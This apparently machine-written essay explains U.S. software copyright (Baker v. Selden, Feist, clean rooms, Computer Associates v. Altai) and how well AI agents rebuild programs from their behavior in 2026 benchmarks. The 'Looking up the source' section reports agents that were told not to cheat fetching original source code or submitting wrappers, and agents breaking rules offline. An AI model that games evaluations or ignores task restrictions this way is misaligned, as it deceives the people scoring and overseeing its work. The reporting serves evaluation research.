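# Software Copyright When AI Can Rebuild a Program from Its Behavior

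## What the law protects in a computer program

Software copyright gives the owner of a program the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute its code. It gives the owner no right over what the program does, so a competitor may write new code that does the same job and sell the result, which is called a behavioral clone. Companies have made behavioral clones since the early 1980s, and for most of that time the work took teams of engineers months or years. AI agents can now do much of it in days. Whether the old rules still make sense now that cloning is so much faster depends on a few court decisions, most of them American.

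### One program, five parts

Suppose a small company sells a program that sorts customer lists. When a shop opens a file of ten thousand customers, the program puts them in order by surname, files McDonald and MacDonald together, merges entries that seem to describe the same person, and shows a table with overdue accounts in red. It matches Bill Hayes to William Hayes using a list of 300 nicknames that the company's programmers put together.

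The programmers wrote all this as source code, which is text in a programming language, with comments and named variables, divided into functions. A compiler then turned the text into a binary, the machine-readable file that customers receive and run. The program also has an interface (API), the names and rules that other programs use to call it. For example, a billing program might send it the command "sort_customers" and the name of a file. The screen display is what the shop's staff see, including the colors and icons. Behavior is what the program does with a given input, including any quirks.

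Copyright treats the parts of a program differently. *Title 17* of the U.S. Code, which contains the Copyright Act, defines a computer program as a set of instructions that a computer uses "directly or indirectly" to bring about a certain result. A computer uses the binary directly and the source code indirectly, after compilation. Courts protect both as literary works, a category that also includes catalogs and directories.

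Copyright can protect a program's screen display separately from its code. The U.S. Copyright Office has noted several video game cases in which courts protected the pictures on the screen as an audiovisual work. The law was long unclear for other programs. When the U.S. Copyright Office (1988) decided that one registration could cover a program and its screens together, it found little guidance from courts on screens outside games. It did cite one court that had refused to protect input formats, the layouts users must follow when entering data. On the sorting program's screen, hand-drawn icons have a fair claim to protection, but an alphabetical table of names has almost none.

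The easiest part to classify is the program's behavior, which copyright does not protect. The interface is the hardest, because a programmer chooses its names freely, but the billing program stops working if anyone changes them.

### The idea–expression distinction

That rule predates computers. In 1859 Charles Selden copyrighted a book explaining a new system of bookkeeping. It had an introductory essay and blank forms, whose ruled columns and headings showed a whole day, week or month of business on one page or two facing pages. Baker later sold account books that achieved the same result but arranged the columns differently and used different headings. Selden's side sued and won in the lower court.

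The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment in *Baker v. Selden*. (Lawyers usually cite the case as 1879, although the Court's official record dates it 19 January 1880.) Justice Bradley distinguished the book from the art it teaches. A doctor who publishes a book about a new medicine can stop others from printing the book, but not from making the medicine. The doctor would need a patent to stop them from making it, and the Patent Office grants one only after examining whether the invention is new. Copyright involves no such examination, so letting an author own a method through a book would be, in Bradley's words, "a surprise and a fraud upon the public".

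Selden's lawyers argued, reasonably, that nobody could use the system without drawing much the same lines and headings. Bradley answered that when an art cannot be practiced without the author's diagrams, or similar ones, the diagrams are "necessary incidents" of the art and the public may use them too. He limited this to using the diagrams to practice the art, so a rival textbook that reprinted them to teach the system would still infringe. He also excluded ornamental designs and pictures, whose whole purpose is to please the viewer, and the icons in the sorting program belong in that category.

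Congress wrote the principle into the Copyright Act of 1976. Section 102(b) of *Title 17* of the U.S. Code denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", whatever form the author gives it. Under this idea–expression distinction, copyright covers how someone has written a thing, but not the idea, method or function that the writing carries out. The U.S. Copyright Office treats formulas and algorithms as unprotected, so copyright leaves anyone free to use the program's technique for sorting its ten thousand names.

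The distinction is harder to apply to programs than to books. Selden's book explained a system that a bookkeeper carried out by hand, whereas source code both sets out a method and, once compiled, performs it. Some people worried in the 1970s that copyright in programs would therefore extend to the methods inside them. The House committee responsible for the 1976 Act replied in its report that copyright covers the programmer's expression but not the processes a program embodies. That settled the principle, but not where expression ends and method begins between a single line of code and the bare idea of sorting customers. Much of the later litigation is about that boundary.

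Nobody owns the fact that people call William "Bill." But the Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright* (2024), a model jury instruction, notes in its commentary that compilations of facts generally can have copyright. If the programmers used some judgment in choosing the 300 nicknames in their list, they may own the selection as a whole.

### How an owner proves infringement

A copyright plaintiff must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original expression from the work. The Supreme Court set out this test in its 1991 *Feist* decision, and the Ninth Circuit's *17.5 Copyright Infringement* states it for juries in California and the other western states.

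Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts usually infer it from access and substantial similarity. The Ninth Circuit's *17.18 Copyright Infringement* defines access as a reasonable opportunity to view or copy the work before the new one was created. Under its *17.17 Copying*, the jury may presume copying if the owner shows access and the protected parts of the two works are substantially similar. An owner with no evidence of access can still succeed if the similarity is so striking that coincidence cannot explain it.

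The defendant may rebut the presumption by showing independent creation, which is a complete defense because copyright forbids only copying. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist* (1991) gives the example of two poets who write the same poem without knowing of each other. Both poems are legally original because neither poet copied, so neither can sue the other. The defense succeeded in a 1971 case about jeweled pins even though the defendants had seen the plaintiff's pin and theirs looked obviously similar. The appeals court upheld a finding that they had designed their own.

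In the Ninth Circuit's *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a dispute over the song "Stairway to Heaven", the judges took some trouble to pull apart two questions that lawyers often run together under the name of substantial similarity:

- Did the defendant copy at all? Here any telling resemblance counts as evidence, including resemblance in things that nobody owns.
- Did the defendant take too much of what the owner does own? Here only protected expression counts.

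This separation matters a great deal for behavioral clones. Suppose a rival program files McDonald with MacDonald and matches the same 300 nicknames as the original. Its makers plainly studied the original and are unlikely to deny it. Their defense is that they took only what the law leaves free and wrote the code themselves. The owner then has to find protected expression in the clone, and even identical behavior is not enough to establish that.

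The western courts judge that second question with two tests, which the Ninth Circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity* describes. The first objectively compares specific expressive elements, and the second considers the impression that the works as a whole make on an ordinary audience. The copyright owner must satisfy both. It is easier to imagine an ordinary audience listening to a song than reading source code. In *Skidmore*, the jury found that the band's members had access to the earlier song, "Taurus," and the guitarist, Jimmy Page, admitted to owning the album it was on. The claim failed because the jury found no similarity in the original elements of "Taurus."

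The judges in that case also abolished a rule that let an owner with strong proof of access show less similarity. An AI model may have seen a program's code during training, and an owner could offer this training exposure as evidence of access. In the western states, at least, the owner would still have to show that the new code resembles the old.

### Derivative works and fair use

A copyright owner's rights cover more than exact copies. A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one. Erickson (2006) gives the standard example of a film made from a book, which only the owner of the book's copyright may make or permit. The statutory definition also includes translations and any other form in which someone recasts, transforms or adapts a work. A programmer who rewrote the sorting program's source code line by line in another programming language would very likely produce a derivative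 work, even though every word would change. A person who uses someone else's material unlawfully gets no copyright in the parts of the new work that contain it.

The definition of a derivative work cannot cover a program merely because it behaves like an earlier one. If every program that did the same job as an earlier one were legally "based on" it, section 102(b) would have no effect.

Even someone who has copied protected code may have a defense in fair use, which permits some copying without a license. Courts weigh four factors, which section 107 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17* lists:

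1. the purpose and character of the use, for example whether it is commercial or educational;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part is in relation to the whole;
4. the effect on the work's value or its potential market.

No formula combines the fair use factors. The House committee thought an exact rule impossible, and it didn't want to freeze the doctrine in a statute, "especially during a period of rapid technological change". As a result, nobody can be sure a fair use defense will succeed until a court rules on it. Someone who copies nothing that copyright protects doesn't need the defense.

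### The neighboring rights

Four other bodies of law can restrict a clone that copyright allows. A patent gives its owner a limited-time monopoly on an invention, such as a new method of matching duplicate customers, even against people who invent it independently. Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company keeps confidential, such as unpublished source code, against those who obtain it by improper means. A contract, usually the program's license terms, can bar a customer who accepts it from taking the program apart. Anti-circumvention law forbids breaking the technical locks that control access to a copyrighted work. The law firm Reed Smith points out that avoiding copyright liability through a rewrite is no defense to a patent or trade secret claim.

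### Black-box and white-box study

What ends up in the copy depends largely on how the rewriter studies the original. In *Recreating Adobe*, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz (2026) describes black-box study, in which the rewriter only runs the program and observes its inputs and outputs, and white-box study, in which the rewriter examines the code.

A black-box rewriter of the sorting program would feed it test files. A file with McDonald, MacDonald and Mace in the wrong order would reveal the rule about surnames. Files full of Bills and Williams would reveal the nicknames, but only those the rewriter thinks to try. The rewriter never sees how the programmers divided the work into functions or what they named anything, so it cannot copy those choices, but it can still copy whatever shows on the screen.

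White-box study is easy when the owner has published the source code. When customers have only the binary, it requires decompilation, which reconstructs readable source code from the compiled program. The reconstruction is imperfect because compiling usually removes comments and variable names. Decompilation used to take months or years of skilled labor. Guadamuz explains that language models can now read the output, infer what each function is for, and rewrite it in another language.

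Guadamuz also thinks that decompiled code is unlikely to share any of its text with the original source. That is probably right about the wording, but copyright also protects the binary that the decompiler works from. Much of the original's sequence and structure can survive decompilation, as can the complete list of 300 nicknames. Decompilation also involves copying the binary, and the rewriter may need fair use to excuse that copy even if none of it remains in the finished clone.

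| How the rewriter works | What the new program takes | Likely position in copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the original and writes new code | Behavior, and perhaps the look of the screen | Free, apart from protected artwork on the screen |
| Writes from a description by somebody else who read the code (a clean room) | Behavior and methods | Free, if the description carries over no expression |
| Reads source or decompiled code, then writes a new version | Behavior, methods and possibly structure or the nickname list | Depends on how much expression survives |
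| Translates the code line by line | Nearly everything except the wording | Derivative work; needs permission |

These rules apply whatever a rewrite costs, but in practice much of a program's protection came from the expense of rewriting it. Reed Smith describes this expense as a natural barrier, because a careful rewrite needed so much engineering and legal oversight that a company was usually better off paying for a license. The owner of the sorting program could accept a law that left its behavior free to copy, because few rivals would bother to rebuild it. Most of the leading cases date from when rewriting was expensive, which raises the question of what remains protected once it costs little.

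## How much of a program AI can rebuild by watching it run

Rewriting a program has become cheap only if AI agents can do the work. An agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and edits files without a person directing each step. In 2026, three research teams withheld the source code of real programs and tested, roughly, whether agents could copy the programs after watching them run. The agents rebuilt many small and medium-sized command-line programs exactly or almost exactly. They did much worse with apps that people operate on a screen, and none of the teams tested with live data or large numbers of users.

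### Command-line programs

A user runs a command-line program by typing a command, and the program outputs text or files. The customer-sorting program would work this way if it had no screen display and the shop typed a command and a file name to get a sorted list. Command-line programs are convenient for testing clones because a computer can compare two outputs character by character.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 open-source programs with a median length of about 8,600 lines of code, the largest of which has 2.7 million. The researchers compiled each program and gave an AI agent only the binary and the user documentation, with no internet connection. The agent could run the binary on any input, but file permissions stopped it from reading or decompiling the file. It then had to write a replacement in a programming language of its choice.

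Another agent wrote the tests used to score the replacements, typically about 770 per program. Each test runs the replacement on one input and checks that it prints the same text, or creates the same files, as the original. The agent building the replacement never sees the tests. A program counts as fully solved only if its replacement passes every test.

Yang and colleagues reported in May 2026 that none of the nine models they tested had fully solved any program. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on six of the 200 programs (3%). Passing 95% of the tests is much weaker than solving the program, because the failures may all fall on one feature that customers need. The team warns that even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw.

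Within a week, Lieret (2026), a co-author of the benchmark, announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had fully solved the first program. In July, though, *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) still reported that the strongest models, including GPT-5.5, fully solved less than 1% of programs.

Scores for later models are harder to interpret. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi gives 84% to 93% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Claude Opus 4.8. These are almost certainly average shares of tests passed, so they don't show how many programs either model fully solved. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, was difficult to test because, according to the article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, its safeguards caused a 100% fallback rate to the less capable Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench. A customer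 who asked Fable 5 to clone a binary would presumably have triggered the same safeguards.

*MirrorCode*, the other command-line benchmark, produced far more successes. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, built it with METR, which measures what AI models can do, and announced the full version in June in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The benchmark has 25 target programs, including compression tools and interpreters for small programming languages.

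The agent in MirrorCode can run the original program with any input and read the output, but it cannot look inside the program. It also receives documentation and a set of example tests, and it can check its code against those tests any number of times.

An agent that had every test could cheat by writing a lookup table, a program that only stores the right answer to each test. Epoch AI therefore hides an average of 34% of the tests from the agent, and a lookup table fails on those. An agent solves a program only if its version matches the original's output exactly on every test, including the hidden ones.

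At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model reliably rebuilt the smallest programs, but none rebuilt any of the large ones. Failed attempts usually still passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30% of the tasks. Its current leaderboard excludes the small programs and allows seven days per attempt, so newer scores aren't comparable with these.

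The best-known example is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, and the one they failed was for an obscure command that edits date annotations. Gotree therefore counts as unsolved under MirrorCode's rule, although few customers would notice the difference. Strict scoring can understate how useful a clone would be to someone who wants to sell it.

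Opus 4.7 solved more than half of MirrorCode but none of ProgramBench. The programs differ, but so does the agents' effort. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench task, a small fraction of the cost of gotree, while one run on a large MirrorCode program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. ProgramBench's agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98% of runs, so its limits rarely stopped them. GPT-5.4 typically submitted after only 17 commands. MirrorCode's agents also had example tests that showed them what was still wrong.

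MirrorCode is probably the better guide to what a determined rival can do, because a company cloning a competitor's product would spend more than four dollars and could make its own example tests by running the original. The company would also have to care about speed, which ProgramBench doesn't measure. ProgramBench compares only outputs, so a replacement could pass all its tests and still run far more slowly than the original.

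### Why agents miss behavior

Some failures come from poor working habits. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-5.5's attempt to rebuild gomplate, a ProgramBench program that fills in text templates and has a large library of functions. At its fourth step, the agent obtained a list of all the function groups, but it never went back to six of them. It left those six out of the finished program, which caused 126 tests to fail. A smaller model mostly tried the functions mentioned in the introductory documentation.

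Their remedy is to split the job between two agents. The first only studies the program and writes down what it does, including its error messages and edge cases. The second writes the code using that description. This raised test pass rates by 6.9% to 21.3% across four models. The arrangement is a bit like a clean room, except that the first agent has not read any source code and the second may still run the original program. The improvement suggests that early ProgramBench scores partly reflected how the researchers had organized the work, and that anyone can get better results from the same models.

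Better organization helps less when the agent cannot choose the inputs. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write code that makes the same moves as 75 small hidden programs that play games such as poker. An agent could watch a hidden program play and design opponents to draw out its behavior, but could not choose the positions it faced. Each attempt was scored by how far it closed the gap between a simple starter program's moves and the hidden program's.

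The twelve models tested closed between 34% and 72% of the gap on average. Even the best one almost perfectly matched only 7 of the 75 hidden programs. The longest of these programs had roughly 500 lines, about a thirtieth of the length of gotree. The comparison is rough because the agents had only five rounds to refine their guesses, but it indicates that a program's size matters less than whether the person copying it can run it on any input they choose. A bank's fraud filter is closer to the hidden poker player than to gotree, since an outsider sees only how it reacts to the payments they are able to make.

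### Apps and websites

The third test, *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used 54 real applications: 28 websites, such as Reddit, Trello and Google Maps, and 26 Android apps. Like most people who use software, the agent worked through the screen. It saw each application only as pixels and could click, swipe and type, but it had no access to the page's code or to network traffic. After exploring for as long as it chose, it built a working replica and checked it.

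An OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then used each replica and scored it against a hidden list of requirements. A typical requirement is that a user can create an item and find it again in another view. Each requirement earned full credit if it worked, half if it partly worked, a quarter if it was a placeholder and nothing if it was broken. The replica's fidelity score is the average across requirements. Layout and wording did not count, so a replica could get a full score without copying any of the artwork that copyright might protect.

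The Chinese model Kimi K3 did best, with a fidelity of 0.530, and fully reproduced 22.9% of the requirements. Four other models took part:

- DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 0.472.
- GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.362.
- OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.352.
- Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.277.

These figures come from 42 of the 54 applications, with one run per model on each.

The test probably understates what AI could do in November 2026, because it did not test the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra served only as the judge, and none of the five models tested was a Fable or Mythos model, although Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Some of the agents also explored very little. Opus 4.8 averaged 59 actions and 25 minutes per application, while Kimi K3 averaged 134 actions and nearly two hours.

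The agents fell short in both exploring and building. The researchers found evidence that Kimi K3 had reached only about 38% of the requirements while exploring, and its replicas earned an average credit of about 0.6 on the ones it had reached. On the websites, the five models did best at browsing and navigation, with an average credit of 0.487. They did worst at automation (rules that make an application act by itself), with an average of 0.058. Very little of an automation rule is visible on the screen until something triggers it.

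Xu and colleagues excluded features that no single machine can faithfully reproduce, including payments, live data, collaboration between users and connections to outside services. The fidelity scores therefore don't measure much of what people use Reddit or Google Maps for.

### Memorized code

The programs in ProgramBench and MirrorCode are open source, so the models may have seen their code in training. An agent that relies on memory of the original code might do worse on a closed program whose code it has never seen. Whether a model saw the code in training is also relevant to the legal question of access.

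Epoch AI screened its target programs for signs that the models had memorized them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concluded that memorization did not dominate the results, but it could not rule out that it helped. It expects the results to carry over to unfamiliar code. That is a reasonable conclusion about ability, but it would not help a defendant much in a case about a particular program, because a model can fail to recite a program's code when a researcher prompts it and still reproduce a piece of that code while solving a related problem.

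Yang and colleagues also made the agents write each replacement in a different programming language from the original, to try to keep them from reciting remembered code. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models, and barely changed for the rest. The researchers suspect that the rule sometimes pushed a model toward a language it handled better, which makes the result hard to interpret. Even a clear result would not settle the legal question, because an agent that rewrites remembered code in another language is still translating the original.

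The structure of the new code is more helpful to a defendant. Replacements that passed at least three quarters of the tests had a median of 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals. For the four models that the researchers examined more closely, the replacements had between 10% and 29% as many functions as the originals. Missing features may explain some of that difference. But programs built so differently are unlikely to share much of their overall organization, even if the model reproduces a few functions from memory. Lieret noted that when GPT-5.5 solved its first ProgramBench task at two different settings, it wrote one solution in C and the other in Python.

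### Looking up the source

An agent with internet access can find an open-source program's code without having to remember it. Yang and colleagues repeated their test with four models, giving them unrestricted internet access and telling them not to cheat. Nine AI judges then read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had looked up the source code or submitted a wrapper, a thin layer of new code that runs the original program.

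The judges flagged 36% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% by Claude Opus 4.6, 20% by Gemini 3 Flash, and 1% by GPT-5 mini. Source lookup accounted for 79% to 95% of the flagged runs. The exact rates are uncertain because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger models.

This may be the paper's most important result for a company that wants to defend a clone. Telling an agent to work only from a program's behavior does not ensure that it will. An agent that downloads the source has switched from black-box to white-box study, perhaps without its user noticing, and the program's owner could use the record of the run as direct evidence of access. A company that cuts off the agent's internet access and keeps complete records is much better placed to defend its clone.

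Cutting off internet access may not be enough to stop agents from cheating. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs a separate coding benchmark, notes that the ProgramBench team has also reported agents breaking the rules while offline. Tighter controls seem to work. Epoch AI removes the original program before scoring, and none of the agents it told to cheat on MirrorCode succeeded. Chen and colleagues banned decompilers as well as source lookup, and gave a zero to any run in which an automated judge found a violation.

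### Which programs are within reach

An AI agent could easily rebuild the customer-sorting program today because the program is small, runs on the customer's own computer, and always gives the same output for the same file. The agent would quickly find the rule about McDonald and MacDonald. It could also try thousands of names overnight to look for nicknames, which few human rewriters would have had the patience to do.

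Large programs are harder to rebuild. FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and the interpreter for the PHP programming language each run to hundreds of thousands of lines, and no model in the original ProgramBench test managed to rebuild either. But an agent with enough time can observe everything they do by running them, and given how quickly scores on MirrorCode rose in a year, their size is unlikely to protect them for long. The same is probably true of screen-based apps that keep their data on one device, although the agents in SWE-Recreation still fell far short.

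Online services are different because much of their value never reaches the user's machine. An agent could write a map application or a discussion site, but the map would have no live traffic data and the site would start with no members or discussions. If the owner keeps the program's logic on a server, as with the bank's fraud filter, a customer has no binary to study and can learn only from the server's responses. A better model could guess more from those responses, but the owner can limit how many each customer gets or close the account.

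## The IBM PC clones and Computer Associates v. Altai: the clean room

The first behavioral clones to change an industry imitated a very small program, the BIOS (basic input-output system) of the IBM PC. IBM built the PC, which went on sale in August 1981, almost entirely from parts and software that anyone could buy. The main exception was the BIOS, about eight kilobytes of built-in code that started the machine and let other programs use its hardware. A rival computer could run all the software written for IBM's only if its own BIOS responded in the same way. Companies spent months writing their own versions and carefully controlled who saw IBM's code.

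### Rebuilding the BIOS

Columbia Data Products, a small Maryland company, released the first IBM PC-compatible computer in June 1982. Its engineers recreated the BIOS in a clean room, without looking at IBM's code, according to the Computer History Museum's *Send in the Clones*. Compaq announced its portable computer that November.

IBM had printed the BIOS code in a manual, and a few companies copied it. In the Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion recalls Compaq's lawyers warning that anyone who had glanced at the code could taint the whole project. Compaq therefore split the job between two people. One read IBM's code and wrote a specification of what it did. The other, who had never seen the code, wrote Compaq's version from the specification. The work took nine months, and Compaq sold 53,000 computers in its first year of sales.

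Phoenix, a Boston software company, wrote a BIOS to license to other computer makers. It did this in 1983 and early 1984, expecting IBM to sue, according to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*. As extra precautions, Phoenix chose a programmer who didn't know the Intel chip family IBM used and kept a file of memos with all the information that programmer received, according to the podcast Advent of Computing (2019).

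### How the procedure works

The early clone makers differed in the details, but a full clean room runs roughly as follows:

1. The company chooses a second team whose members have never seen the original code, and records that fact.
2. The first team studies the original and writes a specification. It states what the program does with each input, but it quotes no code.
3. A lawyer reads the specification and removes anything that copyright might protect.
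4. The second team writes the new program from the approved specification.
5. If something is unclear, the second team asks in writing, and the answer goes through the same review.
6. The company keeps every version of the specification, every question and answer, and dated drafts of the new code.

In a clean room copy of the customer-sorting program, the first team could give the second team the rule that McDonald belongs with MacDonald, but not the names of the original functions. The list of 300 nicknames is harder, because the new program needs a list like it and the owner may have copyright in the selection. A cautious lawyer would let the first team pass on only the instruction to match common nicknames and have the second team compile its own list.

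### Whom IBM sued

The story that IBM sued Phoenix and lost is almost certainly false, though many web pages repeat it. One of them, *Clone Wars*, credits the victory to Phoenix's records but names no case. *IBM Competitors Scramble to Produce Clones of Firm's Personal Computer AT* (Kneale, 1985), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that IBM had sued Eagle and Corona the year before and settled with both. The article describes Phoenix as supplying 15 computer makers and offering its customers insurance against legal action by IBM. If IBM had lost to Phoenix, the ruling would also have been a landmark on clean rooms, and lawyers would still cite it.

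Eagle's settlement required it to stop production and write a new BIOS, according to the Computer History Museum. The blog post *Apple prevails over Franklin, August 30, 1983* lists Eagle among the companies that had used a clean room, which is hard to reconcile with those terms. An appeals court had strengthened IBM's position in August 1983 by ruling for Apple against Franklin, which had copied the Apple II. The ruling established that copyright covers operating software built into a machine. Columbia and Compaq had taken their precautions before it was clear that the law required them.

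IBM pursued similar claims into the 1990s against Matsushita, Kyocera and others, and those also ended in settlements. The PC clone disputes therefore set no precedent on whether using a clean room avoids copyright infringement.

### NEC v. Intel

Clean room evidence first succeeded in an American trial in a case about microcode, the instructions inside a processor that tell it which transistors to switch. NEC had designed its V20 and V30 chips as alternatives to Intel's 8088 and 8086, and Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Intel pointed to similar errors in both companies' microcode and to the unusual speed of NEC's work. NEC replied that the hardware had forced the similarities.

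To support this, NEC hired an outside contractor to write new microcode from specifications alone. Some of the contractor's routines resembled both NEC's and Intel's. The contractor had not seen Intel's code, so the likeness probably came from what the chip had to do. The court found this evidence persuasive, according to the trade site SmarterMSP. In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.* (1989), Judge Gray held that copyright protects microcode but that NEC had not infringed. According to Tech Monitor, he also found that Intel had forfeited its copyrights by letting chips be distributed without a copyright notice, so Intel would have lost in any case.

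NEC set up its clean room as an experiment for the trial, to find out what someone who had never seen Intel's code would write. It had not used a clean room to write the microcode it sold. A company accused of cloning could now run the same kind of experiment with an AI agent for a few dollars, though the result would prove little if the model's training data included the original code.

### Whelan v. Jaslow: a program with one idea

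In the 1980s, courts disagreed about how much of a program copyright covers beyond the text of its code. The Third Circuit took the broadest view in 1986, in *Whelan Associates v. Jaslow Dental Laboratory*. The Jaslow laboratory had an agreement to market a program called Dentalab. Many smaller laboratories had computers that couldn't run it, so in 1982 Rand Jaslow began writing a program in another programming language to do much the same job. The court held that he had infringed by copying Dentalab's structure, even though he had not copied its code.

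The court reasoned that a program's purpose is its idea, and that everything not necessary to that purpose is expression. It defined Dentalab's idea as "the efficient management of a dental laboratory". Because there are many ways to manage a dental laboratory, almost everything else about the program counted as expression.

This rule would greatly favor the owner of the customer-sorting program. The program's idea would be keeping a shop's customers in order. A programmer could do that without filing McDonald next to MacDonald, so even that filing rule might count as expression, and the owner could object to almost any faithful clone.

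### Altai: the copied version and the rewrite

The Second Circuit, which includes New York, rejected the Whelan rule six years later. Computer Associates sold a program called CA-SCHEDULER, which scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. Its ADAPTER component translated the scheduler's requests for whichever of three operating systems the mainframe used. Altai sold a rival scheduler called ZEKE and wanted it to run on a second operating system. James Williams of Altai recruited Claude Arney, an old friend who was a programmer at Computer Associates, to do the work. When Arney left in January 1984, he took copies of ADAPTER's source code, knowingly violating his employment agreements.

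Arney persuaded Williams that ZEKE needed a component like ADAPTER, without saying where he got the idea. Arney wrote the component, which Altai called OSCAR 3.4, in four months, with versions for both operating systems. About 30% of the code came from ADAPTER. The trial judge accepted that nobody else at Altai knew about the copying, although Williams worked in the next office and Arney came to him with questions several times a day.

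Computer Associates learned of the copying in July 1988 and sued. Williams asked Arney which sections he had copied, but never looked at ADAPTER himself. He then excluded Arney from the rewrite and gave it to eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR. They had a description of the operating system services that ZEKE needed, and they finished OSCAR 3.5 in about six months. Altai sent it to existing customers as a free upgrade.

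Altai's clean room for OSCAR 3.5 was less strict than Compaq's. Altai wanted to keep as much of the old version as it legally could, so Arney had presumably written some of the remaining code with ADAPTER's source code at hand.

The trial judge awarded Computer Associates $364,444 for the first version, OSCAR 3.4, and Altai dropped its appeal. He found no copyright infringement in the second version, OSCAR 3.5. In *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, Judge Walker (1992) upheld that finding for the appeals court, which sent a separate trade secret claim back to the lower court. Both courts assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER when it wrote OSCAR 3.5, so keeping the eight programmers away from the code did not help Altai on access. Altai won because the remaining similarities did not amount to copying of protected expression.

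### Abstraction, filtration, comparison

Walker thought the Whelan rule misunderstood how programs work. A program consists of many subroutines, each with its own purpose and therefore its own idea, so a court can't sensibly treat everything below the program's overall purpose as expression. His opinion set out a three-step test.

In the first step, abstraction, the court breaks the owner's program into levels, from the lines of code up to its overall purpose. In the second, filtration, it removes whatever copyright doesn't protect at each level. That includes ideas, anything a programmer needs to do the task efficiently, and anything already in the public domain. It also includes anything dictated by outside circumstances, such as the hardware, compatibility with other programs, the demands of the customer's industry or common programming practice. In the third, comparison, the court checks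 whether the defendant copied any of what remains and considers how important the copied part is to the owner's program as a whole.

Very little of ADAPTER that survived filtration was also in OSCAR 3.5. Virtually no lines of code were identical. The two programs used many of the same operating system services because the operating system and the scheduler required them. Their organization charts were alike because both were simple and obvious. A few parameter lists (the information that passes in and out of a subroutine) and macros (single instructions that set off a series of operations) did resemble protected parts of ADAPTER. The trial judge found these lists and macros too minor to matter, and in any case Computer Associates had not proved that they were substantially similar.

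The Altai test filters out efficient structures because programmers generally aim for efficiency, so two of them working separately may well arrive at the same design. Walker concluded that such a similarity is weak evidence of copying. The same reasoning probably applies to AI-written code, because models have learned from a great deal of conventional code and often produce conventional solutions.

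### The test on a small program

Suppose the customer-sorting program has 4,000 lines of C code. An AI agent, with no access to the code or the internet, runs it on thousands of test files and writes a clone in Python. The owner sues, and the court applies the test.

| Level | The original | What filtration leaves | The clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | Reads the file, merges duplicates, sorts, shows a table | Nothing; any program for this job needs these steps | Same steps |
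| Operating system services | Opens files and draws a window | Nothing; the operating system dictates these | Same services |
| Sorting rules | Files McDonald with MacDonald | Nothing; a sorting rule is a method | Same rules |
| Parameter lists | Passes 11 settings for merging, in groups the programmers invented | Perhaps the grouping | Passes four settings, grouped differently |
| Nickname list | 300 nicknames | The selection, if choosing it took judgment | 290 of the same nicknames |
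| Code | 4,000 lines of C | Most of the wording | 1,200 lines of Python, none of them copied |

The owner's only serious claim is about the nicknames. If the programmers put in every nickname they could find, the selection involved no judgment and the claim fails. If they left out rare nicknames and those that made the program merge the wrong people, the owner has a respectable argument. The clone's maker would answer that any program that merges the same customers needs the same nicknames. A court could rule for either side. The maker could have avoided the argument by using a public list of nicknames.

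Which program the court filters also matters. The trial judge in Altai had filtered the defendant's program, but Walker preferred to filter the owner's, partly because a court that concentrates on the defendant's program may overlook a small part that was vital to the original. For example, the nickname list is a small part of the clone, but it may be much of the reason the original merges customers so well.

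The test still leaves a lot to judgment. Butler (1992), in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright*, complained that the decision fails to establish a coherent doctrine. The software developer Philip Greenspun expects lawyers and experts to argue a lot about what counts as accepted programming practice, but he thinks a layperson should be able to do the final comparison if an expert has prepared it well. Walker conceded that the limits of protection for program structure were not completely clear. He let trial judges rely on experts in software cases because few judges or jurors can read code.

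Computer Associates also argued that companies would stop investing in program design if copyright didn't protect it broadly. Walker granted that the argument had some merit, but rejected it because the Supreme Court had held in Feist that hard work alone earns no copyright. He also doubted that the industry would suffer. This was easier to predict then, because replacing one component took eight programmers six months.

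### What a clean room proves

A clean room provides evidence of independent creation, because people who never saw the code could not have copied it directly. As in NEC's case, it can also show that a similarity came from the task itself. The records matter most when a case reaches court years later and the copyright owner points to something suspicious, such as an error that both programs share.

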